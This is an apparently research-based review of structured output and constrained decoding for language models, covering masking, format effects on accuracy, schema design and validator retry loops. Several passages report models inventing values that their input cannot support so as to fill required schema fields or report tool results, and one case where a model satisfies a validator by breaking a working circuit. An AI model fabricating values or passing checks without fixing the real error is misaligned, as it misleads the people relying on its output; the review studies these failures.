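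On 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, the simplest full version of SHIM, a logistic regression, cut the average KL divergence to less than a quarter of masking's and beat masking on 12 of the 14. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp, and was probably faster than masking because it avoided long forced endings. It also beat masking on three of four database queries, losing on the one that joined two tables. Fitting takes at most five minutes but must be repeated for each grammar and each language model, so SHIM is impractical for a travel desk that writes a new list of available hotels into the schema for every request.

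### When masking can lower accuracy

SHIM's results measure closeness to the model's own distribution, and the model may be wrong. Developers usually want to know whether the same model gives fewer correct answers with the mask than without it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions masking doesn't make the right answer less likely. This follows from the formula above. If the right answer a fits the schema, its masked probability is p(a) divided by a product of Zs, and since no Z exceeds 1, the result can't be smaller than p(a). In the hotel example, masking leaves the probability of H12 at 0.4, while the ideal correction would raise it to 0.8.

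The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay fixed, and that the mask allows the right answer in the form the model would write it. Each assumption can fail in practice. Developers who add a schema often change the prompt as well. A schema with a single answer field leaves the model no room to reason before answering. A grammar that fixes the spacing or the order of fields may block the text the model would have used to give the right answer. The proof also counts a right answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, while some experiments score such answers differently.

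### The dispute over reasoning in JSON

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models solved reasoning problems less accurately when answering in a JSON schema than in free text. The same year, .txt, the company that makes Outlines, published a reply by Will Kurt, *Say What You Mean*, which attributed the drop to an unfair comparison between the two settings. The company sells constrained decoding, but later experiments have largely supported the objection.

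In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters problems in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced the format. Accuracy rose or fell by a statistically significant amount in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the change appeared with the prompt alone. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, with less visible reasoning.

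Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem on eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and expected format with and without a mask. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in free text, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the right answer from that text 69.4% of the time without a mask and 72.4% with one. Most of the gains came from rules about the answer itself, in this task that it has exactly four letters, rather than from rules that enforced only the format.

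Verma found the opposite pattern in three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. A 25-point loss is far larger than the theorem allows when all else is equal, so something besides the blocking of invalid tokens probably changed. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In one of Verma's early runs, Qwen3-8B scored an impossible 27.2% because the test had cut off the model's reasoning.

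### Two studies of small models

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the largest losses. Its main experiment covers three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 synthetic problems in each of five output modes, for a total of 15,000 generations. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema. Its last column gives the wrong-but-valid rate, the share of all outputs that fit the schema but fail the correctness check.

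| Test | Schema validity | Accuracy | Wrong-but-valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five task types, three models | 61.5% to 100% | 19.7% to 11.0% | 49.5% to 88.9% |
| The same task types, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% to 98.9% | 39.0% to 23.7% | 43.6% to 75.2% |
| Calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% to 100% | 91.5% to 48.0% | 8.5% to 52.0% |

In the first row, accuracy includes right answers inside malformed JSON, which a program could not have used. If those count as failures, the schema lowers accuracy in the main experiment only from 12.0% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, the models found the right answer 32.2% of the time when the prompt only asked for JSON and 5.3% with the schema, but the share of usable right answers rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The schema still did harm, because it turned failures that a parser would have caught into valid records with wrong answers. All of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers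 fitted the schema without enforcement, so the 15.3 points it lost were usable answers.

Although average accuracy fell in the main experiment, enforcement helped SmolLM2-1.7B because it was so poor at writing JSON unaided. Ray's figures imply that its accuracy rose from about 13% to 18.7%, and its share of usable right answers from about 3% to 18.7%. The two Qwen models in the experiment lost 11.9 and 20.0 points of accuracy.

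The calendar task is harder to explain. The model had to turn each of 200 meeting requests into a record with a date, a start time, a duration in minutes, an attendee and a topic. Its output was always valid, with and without enforcement, yet enforcement lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. All 104 failures under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. For a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model gave the correct date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema accepts any whole number from 1 upwards as a duration, so a calendar program would have booked three hours.

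This task needs only copying, no reasoning. By the theorem, accuracy could not have fallen if both modes used the same prompt and the mask allowed the records the model wrote unaided. Accuracy did fall, so the prompts differed, the grammar blocked the model's usual spacing or field order, or the engine had a fault. The prompt Ray prints doesn't list the field names. The model could hardly have guessed all of them 200 times out of 200, which suggests it saw a fuller prompt when working without the mask. The result is weak evidence that masking itself damages answers, but it does show that wrong bookings can rise from 17 to 104 out of 200 without any change in the validity rate.

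*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found gains in content scores instead. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs were valid without a mask, and all were valid with XGrammar or Outlines. XGrammar raised the content score from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.777 to 0.991 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.871 to 0.943 for Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-4B had a perfect score both with and without it.

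The studies differ partly in what they count as correct. On the receipts, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and Chavan scored them zero. The mask forced the models to write numbers, and the same prices then scored 1. Ray's main accuracy measure would have counted those answers as correct even without the mask. The tasks differ too. A model can copy a price from a receipt without working anything out, whereas Ray's arithmetic and logic problems take several steps, and the answer-only schema has no field for those steps. Chavan's gains were also measured on only six of the 14 tasks, because the others have no expected values to compare with.

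Chavan's scores also miss some failures. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email with the results. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema accepted a list with one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and received a full score, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan uses the term "hollow rescue" for an output like this, which has every required field but no meaningful message.

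### Reasoning first, constraining last

Several experiments suggest that leaving a model no room to reason lowers accuracy more than the mask does. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems in free text and 51% in JSON mode, a difference that could be due to chance. When it had to answer with a function call, it solved 10%, because it wrote the call's arguments without reasoning first.

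The easiest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer. The hotel booking needs one if the model has to multiply £180 by three nights before writing `total_gbp`. With Anthropic's service, the reasoning field must be required, because an optional field would come after the total. In a smaller experiment by Ray with four models, a schema with a short rationale field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. Letting the model reason freely and formatting the answer afterwards, which Ray calls a delayed constraint, raised accuracy to 40.7%, with every output valid.

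There are several ways to delay the formatting. Lee and colleagues first asked the model for an answer in free text, then used a second request to put it into the required format. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted answer improved results in 43 combinations and worsened them in 11.

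A single generation can also switch from free text to masking when the model writes a chosen trigger token. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), this added only 5 to 20 tokens. But a trigger that fired too early cut off the reasoning, and performance on school mathematics problems fell by more than 30%. Using only the model's end-of-text token as the trigger solved this, because the model produces that token when it has finished.

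In draft-conditioned decoding, which Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2026, the model writes an unconstrained draft and then generates the masked output with the draft in view. This fits the mathematics above. If the draft already contains H12 and the right dates, the model should give nearly all its probability to allowed tokens, so each Z stays close to 1 and the mask should distort little. Chavan suggests that this method could also restore the missing email call if the draft mentions it. If the draft is wrong, the final record will probably repeat the error in valid JSON.

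Forcing the reasoning itself into a strict format may undo the benefit. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model reviewed its own answers, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when a mask forced the review into typed fields. 23 answers got worse and 11 got better, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Field names as instructions

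The model generates each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the context for the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested how much the name matters in seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The outputs had a reasoning field and an answer field. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

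On school mathematics problems, a longer name for the `steps` field raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. In these runs, the decoder enforced the longer name but the prompt still called the field `steps`. When both used the longer name, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%, so the mismatch may have hurt it more than the wording did. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the effect depended on the sampling settings: it gained 6.4 points when it always chose the most likely token but lost 13.4 when it sampled more randomly.

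These results can't predict which field name will suit a given model, but they make it sensible to show the model the same schema that the decoder enforces, and to test a name change like a prompt change. In the booking, a name such as `customer_requested_step_free_access` might discourage the model from guessing, because it refers to what the email says instead of what the traveller needs.

Tool names matter in a similar way. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) asked each model 32 times to name a tool from its description, then used the name most similar to the others. With the new names, Llama-3.2-3B recognised that no tool was suitable in 60.6% of such cases, up from 43.6%. Most test scores improved, though Qwen2.5-3B became slightly worse at tasks that needed several tools.

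### Larger models

Most of the losses above come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The few measurements on more capable models are reassuring. *The Format Tax* includes three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. With an enforced JSON schema, they scored between 2 points below and 7.6 points above their free-text results on every task. However, these are their makers' cheaper models, and the result doesn't hold for every format. An XML grammar cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

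*The Structured Output Benchmark* compared prompting with schema enforcement on GPT-5.4 and two Gemini Flash models, which had to extract 115 records from audio material. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Strangely, GPT-5.4 passed the benchmark's JSON check less often with enforcement (80.8% of records) than without it (86.9%), a difference of seven records. *When JSON Is Not Enough*, the study of ordering agents, also found almost no difference between modes for its strongest model. None of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026.

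JSON mode can lower even a large model's score. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) compared plain prompting with JSON mode on 21 open models, running four test cases ten times each. Most models' scores changed by no more than five points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a weak model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 0% to 75% with JSON mode, while Hermes-4-405B, one of the largest tested, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempt. With only four cases, one or two prompts that suit a model badly can cause a fall that large. Hermes corrected all its errors when the benchmark returned them with an error message, and finished at 100%, above the 92.5% it reached without JSON mode.

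## Outputs that fit the schema and are still wrong

A schema can cause errors even without a mask, because it determines which answers the model can give. For example, the booking's `step_free_access` field forces the model to make a claim that the email doesn't support.

OpenAI warns in its guide to structured outputs that the model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the fields, because it always tries to follow the schema. This can also happen when the input is relevant but leaves a single field unanswered, as the booking request in the email does.

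### Required fields with no "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models questions that their input could not answer. In one case, models had to describe how people were reacting to a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the input did not include the text of any reply. Usman varied only the output format. The table shows how often the models described reactions they could not have seen.

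| Model | Free text | Schema with an "insufficient evidence" option | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. In free text it almost always wrote that it had no replies to work from, but when the schema required a sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials. Haiku and Opus scored low in the last column mainly because they wrote prose explanations instead of JSON, Haiku in every trial and Opus in 39 of 53. They could do this because the schema was only in the prompt. A mask would have blocked the prose, but Usman did not test these two models with one.

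A warning in the prompt may not help. Usman tested an instruction not to infer people's feelings, and it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, when the required fields were in place. The test had only ten trials per model.

### Closed lists of labels

An `enum` can force a wrong answer even when the customer's request is clear. Suppose the schema again allows only H12 and H31, and the customer asks for the Station Hotel, which the travel desk doesn't sell. The record must name H12 or H31, and nothing in it will show that the customer wanted a different hotel.

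Usman's second test used 20 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment for all 20, such as "frustrated" for a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts. The same schema required a quotation from the customer, but GPT-5.5 didn't invent any. It wrote phrases such as "no quote available" instead, which it could do because the quotation field accepted free text, while the sentiment field accepted only labels from a list.

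Some developers tell the model to pick an arbitrary label. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs the model to fill any required field it cannot extract with the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first value in the `enum`. If the booking schema had a `room_type` field with no default and "single" as its first value, this rule would put two guests in a single room whenever the email didn't specify the type.

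### Lists that are too short or too long

Suppose the travel desk adds a list called `special_requests`, and a customer asks for a cot, a quiet room and a late check-in. An empty list is valid if the schema sets no minimum length, and a list containing only "cot" is valid if the minimum is one. The same kind of gap let Qwen3-0.6B skip the required email in Chavan's test. Merging items causes similar errors. In one example from *When JSON Is Not Enough*, a customer orders "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", and Qwen3-30B returns a single item with a quantity of two and avocado in both.

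A higher minimum produces the opposite error, lists padded with items that don't belong. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements. For documents with fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five, 34.5% of lists had too many items when no minimum was set, 55.4% when the prompt showed the minimum, and 90.1% when a mask enforced it. For an email containing one request, Qwen3.5-9B filled a list of three with the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and "Thanks, Alan".

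The minimum did not have this effect on documents with enough items, so the cause was having too few items to fill the list. Most of the padding was real text from the document, and about half of the extra entries would pass a check for whether they appear in the source.

High minimums are rare. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects, while only 0.3% required two or more. But even a minimum of one can lead models to invent entries. On documents with nothing to extract, the models returned at least one item 34.9% of the time without a minimum and 82.4% of the time when a mask enforced a minimum of one. The travel desk should therefore set no minimum for `special_requests`, even though the schema will then allow outputs that miss a request.

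### Text fields that accept anything

A validator can test a string's length and pattern but not its meaning. The booking's `evidence_quote` needs only one character, so "#" would pass. If a model can't extract a required string, *SO-Bench* tells it to repeat "#" up to the minimum length. GPT-5.5's "no quote available" would pass too. A person would understand it, but a program that quotes the customer from this field would print it in quotation marks.

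Plausible errors are harder to spot. *The Structured Output Benchmark* describes a model that changed "country music artist" in the source to "American country music artist". In another case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model wrote "25 to 35".

### Values that change in copying

Many agents get facts from a tool, such as a hotel search, and then copy them into their output, where they can get any value wrong. Suppose three nights at hotel H12 cost £540 and the model writes 450. The record still fits the schema and stays within the customer's £600 limit, but a check against the catalogue would catch the error.

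Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measured such errors in a working AI travel agent, running 50 queries in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, the model received a list of flights and rewrote it as Markdown, as a JSON block, or under the provider's enforced schema. On average, each format preserved 87% to 89% of the field values. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. The enforced schema did no better overall, but it handled the largest lists, where the other formats lost rows or stopped partway. In the fourth condition, the program sent the flights straight to the user's screen without passing them through the model, so no values could change.

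A follow-up paper by Hoang (2026), *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compares two designs over 24 conversations. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out the whole table of flights again at every turn. In the other, the program stored the flights, and the model only translated requests such as "only afternoon departures" into settings for an ordinary filter. The first design produced a fully correct table in 45.7% of turns and the second in 92.3%. A single missing row makes the whole turn count as wrong. With partial credit, the scores were 82.7% and 98.2%.

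Table size made the biggest difference. The model was right 83% of the time when it had to filter the first five rows of a table, but 6% of the time with the first 100 rows of the same table. More capable models could handle longer tables. GPT-4o-mini began to fail before tables reached ten rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time at 198 rows.

Hoang examined 99 failed turns and found that in 96 of them, nearly every value was correct but the set of rows was wrong. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for the afternoon departures, it listed 45, although the full table had only 11. A schema can't detect this error because a list of 45 real flights is still valid. Hoang works for the company that runs this agent and already uses the second design, and all the data are about flights. But the remedy is simple enough to apply elsewhere.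 The travel desk could have the model choose only the hotel and the dates, then use ordinary code to look up the nightly rate and calculate the total.

### Letting the model answer "not stated"

The usual remedy for a field the source may not answer is to allow null or add an explicit value. For the booking, the travel desk could replace true and false with three labels:

```json
"step_free_access": {
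  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["required", "not_required", "not_stated"]
}
```

An explicit label is clearer than null, which might also mean that the question doesn't apply or that an earlier step failed. It also avoids the common mistake of making a field nullable but leaving null out of its list of allowed values. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a temperature unit has the type `["string", "null"]` but an `enum` that contains only "F" and "C". JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both keywords, so an ordinary validator would reject null.

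The new label lets the model answer honestly, but the model still has to choose it. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 always used the "insufficient evidence" option and Opus 4.8 used it 91% of the time, while Sonnet 4.6 and most of the open-weight models nearly always invented an answer. This did not change when Usman ran about 200 trials on five open-weight models with a decoder mask that allowed the option. No model used it for the sentiment, the themes of the replies or the sample reaction. Two models used it 12 times in total, always for the rating of how controversial the post was.

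When Barali and Paudel enforced a minimum but also allowed "N/A", the share of padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, then had the tool return something unusable. If the tool reported an error, the model passed the error on. If the tool reported success but the value was missing or damaged, the model often presented a value anyway, in up to 45.3% of cases when the tool had blacked out the answer. Over all types of failure, 14.1% of responses either gave an unsupported value or made up a reason for withholding it. Telling the model to begin with a line saying whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" cut this rate to 0.87%. Telling it to check the tool's result, without giving it a named status to report,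 cut the rate only to 6.54%.

The position of the status line may explain part of this success. The model had to indicate whether it had a value before writing one, whereas Usman's models could indicate a missing value only by choosing that option from the possible answers. A travel desk could also put the status first, with a field such as `access_mentioned` before `step_free_access`. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same model, so the benefit would need testing.

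A model can also make the opposite error and write "not stated" when the source contains the answer. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a value where the correct answer is null as a hallucination, and a missing value where the source has one as an omission. Most of the experiments above measure only hallucinations. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the tool failed every time, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. Barali and Paudel measured both errors. They added a line to the prompt telling the model to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. On average, this removed the padding that the minimum had caused, but the models left out 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the schema had no minimum.

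Models also differ in how reliably they avoid calling a function when none is suitable. Verma tested three models on requests of this kind. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%, although Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed. A travel desk can measure how often its own model invents an answer by testing it on emails that don't mention access, and how often it misses one by testing it on emails that do.

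### How often valid orders are wrong

OrderBench, the benchmark in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measures all these errors together in one setting. It consists of 300 restaurant orders in ten categories, such as orders for items that aren't on the menu or that conflict with an allergy. The model must accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. Four models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. These are the results with enforcement:

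| Model | Schema-valid | Fully correct | Wrong but valid | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 30.7% | 69.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted but the restaurant must not carry out as written. For example, Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Qwen3-30B accepted a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer as an extra.

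The middle columns need more careful reading because an order counts as correct only if every item, size, change and dietary constraint matches exactly. Even an order that leaves out a default size is marked wrong. GPT-OSS 120B chose correctly between accepting, asking and rejecting in 98.7% of cases, so most of its failures were in the details of the order. Gemma chose wrongly in 39% of cases, and those choices would still be wrong if the details were scored differently.

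Enforcement raised Llama's share of valid orders from 68.7% to 100%, but its share of fully correct orders rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. If all the correct orders were also valid, the share that were valid but wrong rose from 37% to 64%. Enforcement did reduce Llama's unsafe acceptances, from 13.3% to 8.3%.

OrderBench is synthetic, with a seven-item menu and one message per customer. Its rates are weak evidence about real restaurants, where menus are longer and orders may be simpler.

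### How often extracted values are wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* is larger and uses real text. It tests 21 models, which fill in a schema to answer questions about 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meetings. The models receive the scans and meeting recordings as text, so the benchmark doesn't test how well they process images or audio. The main score is the share of values that exactly match the correct answer. A record that breaks the schema scores zero.

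| Source | Best model | Correct values | Entirely correct records, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 13.0% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | under 1% |

Even GPT-5.4, whose text records almost always fitted the schema, got only 48.6% of them entirely right. Among models with more than 97% schema compliance, 17% to 25% of values were wrong, according to the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives the range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS 20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time.

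The audio score is low partly because the transcripts are long, about 7,400 tokens on average, versus 900 for the text records. Strict scoring also lowers it. "First of December" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "December 1st", and a list with the right entries in a different order can score zero. On a softer measure that gives credit for shared words, the best audio result is 46.4%. The score of 23.7% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the values are false, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many are.

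Excluding invalid records changes the results of the benchmark's test of schema enforcement. Invalid records score zero, so dividing the overall score by the share of valid records gives the approximate accuracy of the valid ones. The table shows each figure for the audio records, first without enforcement and then with it.

| Model | Valid records | Correct values in all records | Correct values in valid records |
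|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% to 95.6% | 23.7% to 27.0% | 27.6% to 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% to 86.9% | 19.0% to 21.2% | 24.6% to 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% to 80.8% | 18.0% to 17.3% | 20.7% to 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many records a program could use, but it changed accuracy within the valid records by less than one percentage point.

Verma found the same in function calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls even without schema enforcement, and adding it left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If enforcement didn't change the calls that were already valid, only about a third of the newly valid ones were correct.

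### Errors in the answer keys

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the benchmark. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that every public benchmark they examined had many wrong or inconsistent answers. They work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors, but their examples come from datasets that anyone can check. *The Structured Output Benchmark* estimates that about 3% of its text records still contained an error after review, too few to explain a score as low as 83%.

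Goh and Mueller also released four datasets with corrected answers, and valid outputs still contained errors. In the personal information dataset, which has 56 possible fields, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of GPT-5's outputs and 44% of Gemini's were right in every field. A booking has only seven fields, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. If each field were correct 97.9% of the time and the errors were independent, about 14% of bookings would still contain a mistake.

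### Newer models

Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and none of the studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. The best of those may well make far fewer errors on a seven-item menu. The most recent evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 used the "insufficient evidence" option without fail, but invented an answer every time that option was missing. In October 2026, Barali and Paudel reported that two newer open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made their lists longer when the schema showed a minimum that the document could not meet. Telling the models that fewer items were fine did not fully undo the effect.

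## Retrying and training until the validator accepts

When a validator rejects an output, most programs prompt the model to try again. Some researchers also use validators in training, rewarding the model for outputs that pass. Both methods make valid outputs more common, but neither helps the validator catch errors it doesn't check for, such as a booking at the wrong hotel.

### The loop

Many Python programs check outputs with Pydantic, a library in which the developer declares a record's fields and rules as a class. Pydantic can generate a JSON Schema from the class. It can also run rules written in ordinary code, such as one that `check_out` must fall after `check_in`. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied a typical loop built around Pydantic. Applied to the hotel booking, it works like this:

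```
messages = schema + customer's email
repeat up to 4 times:
    output = model(messages)
    if the validator accepts output: return it
    messages = messages + error message
report failure
```

Suppose the model writes `"guests": "two"`. The program can reject the record, ask again or repair the record itself.

Rejecting the record doesn't change its content, but the travel desk gets no booking and somebody has to read the email. Asking again produces a new record in which any field may differ, including fields that were right. The program can also repair the record itself. Changing "two" to 2 is harmless, but lowering a £640 total to the schema's £600 maximum would create a valid booking with a false price and remove the only sign that something was wrong.

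Unless the developer chooses a stricter mode, Pydantic makes some repairs by converting values to the declared type and ignoring extra fields. It therefore accepts `"guests": "2"`, which JSON Schema rejects, and stores the number 2. It also drops misspelt optional fields such as `late_arival` without an error.

*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (Hedayati Pirouzan, 2026) describes a program that checks electronic circuits written by a model and makes only safe repairs. It corrects the misspelt component type "rezistor" to "resistor". But when a task called for a relay, which the program didn't support, it reported an error instead of substituting a switch. A circuit with the switch would have run in a simulator without warning, but it would not have been the circuit the user asked for.

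### Why more attempts don't make accepted outputs more accurate

Suppose each attempt is valid with probability v, and both valid and correct with probability c, independently of the others. The loop accepts attempt number i if the first i − 1 attempts fail and this one passes, which has probability (1 − v)^(i − 1) × v. The probability that it accepts a correct record on that attempt is (1 − v)^(i − 1) × c. Adding these up over k attempts gives

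```
accepted               = 1 − (1 − v)^k
accepted and correct   = (c / v) × (1 − (1 − v)^k)
accuracy if accepted   = c / v
```

The number of attempts cancels out of the last line. With v = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Accuracy if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 65.0% | 26.0% | 71.4% |
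| 3 | 97.3% | 69.5% | 27.8% | 71.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one reduces the number of requests that the travel desk's staff handle themselves from 30 in every 100 to about three. Of the 27 requests that staff no longer handle, about eight end in a wrong booking.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a more general formula. If a record is correct with probability p, and the validator accepts correct records with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, then

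```
odds that an accepted record is correct = p / (1 − p) × β / α
```

If every correct booking in the example is valid, then p = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 0.4. The odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71.4%, as before. To improve the odds, the developer needs a better model or a validator that accepts fewer wrong records.

Running the same validator again doesn't help either, because a deterministic program always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The verdicts of other checkers, such as a second language model that judges the answer, can vary, but taking a majority vote over several verdicts can lower accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers pass the checker on most calls. A single call rejects some of these by chance, but a majority vote over many calls accepts them all. Accuracy among accepted answers falls from 56.1% with one call to 50.0%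 with many.

Real requests also differ in difficulty, which makes the result worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with easy and hard tasks, which the checker rejects at different rates. Suppose half the travel desk's emails are easy, with v = 0.9 and c = 0.8, and half are hard, with v = 0.5 and c = 0.2. The averages and the accuracy after one attempt, 71.4%, are the same as before. But most retries go to hard emails, where only 40% of valid records are correct. After three attempts, the accuracy of accepted bookings falls to 66.1%, and 31.8% of all requests end in a wrong booking.

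### Retrying compared with masking

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared retry loops with the providers' own schema enforcement on the schemas of *JSONSchemaBench*, allowing up to five retries. The table shows the share of schemas for which each method produced a valid output, and the time it took.

| Method | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
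| Provider's schema enforcement | 50.2%, 1.7 s | 77.9%, 1.9 s |
| Retrying from scratch | 94%, 4.1 s | 97%, 3.2 s |
| Retrying with the error message | 94%, 3.6 s | 98%, 3.1 s |

Most of the advantage came before any retry. Without enforcement, the models' first attempts passed for 86% and 91% of schemas, because the models could try schemas that the providers' engines don't support. A developer who designs a schema within the provider's limits would gain much less. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* also notes that models may be unusually good at JSON Schema because they saw so much of it in training, so a less common format might need masking.

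The figures also show that attempts on the same schema are far from independent. If each attempt independently had an 86% chance of passing, six attempts would leave almost no failures, but 6% of schemas still failed with GPT-5 nano. Some schemas are hard for the model, and error messages helped most on those. On the two hardest sets of GitHub schemas, retrying with the error message produced valid outputs for 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points more schemas than retrying from scratch. On the other sets, the gain was at most 2.5 points. The study measured only validity, so we don't know whether the content of the extra valid outputs was correct.

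### What an error message changes

An error message changes the model's next attempt, so the accuracy of later attempts may be higher or lower than c/v. A message that helps the model find a misread date can make the retry better than the first attempt, but the model can also pass the validator without fixing the underlying mistake. Suppose that after the message, the second booking is valid 90% of the time but correct only 30% of the time. Two attempts then produce a valid record for 97% of requests instead of 91%, but 38% of requests end in a wrong booking instead of 26%.

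The validator in the circuit study tests how the components connect, but not whether they are the ones the user requested. Hedayati Pirouzan recorded 45 circuits by GPT-4o-mini before and after a repair loop that sent the validator's error messages back to the model. The share that passed the validator rose from 40.0% to 84.4%, a gain of 20 circuits, while the share with the requested components rose only from 66.7% to 71.1%, a gain of two.

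In one case the repair broke a working circuit. The task was to connect a temperature sensor to a small computer, and the validator flagged a connection point that wasn't attached to anything. The model added a resistor, which satisfied the validator but short-circuited the sensor. The simulator had accepted the circuit before this change but would not run it afterward.

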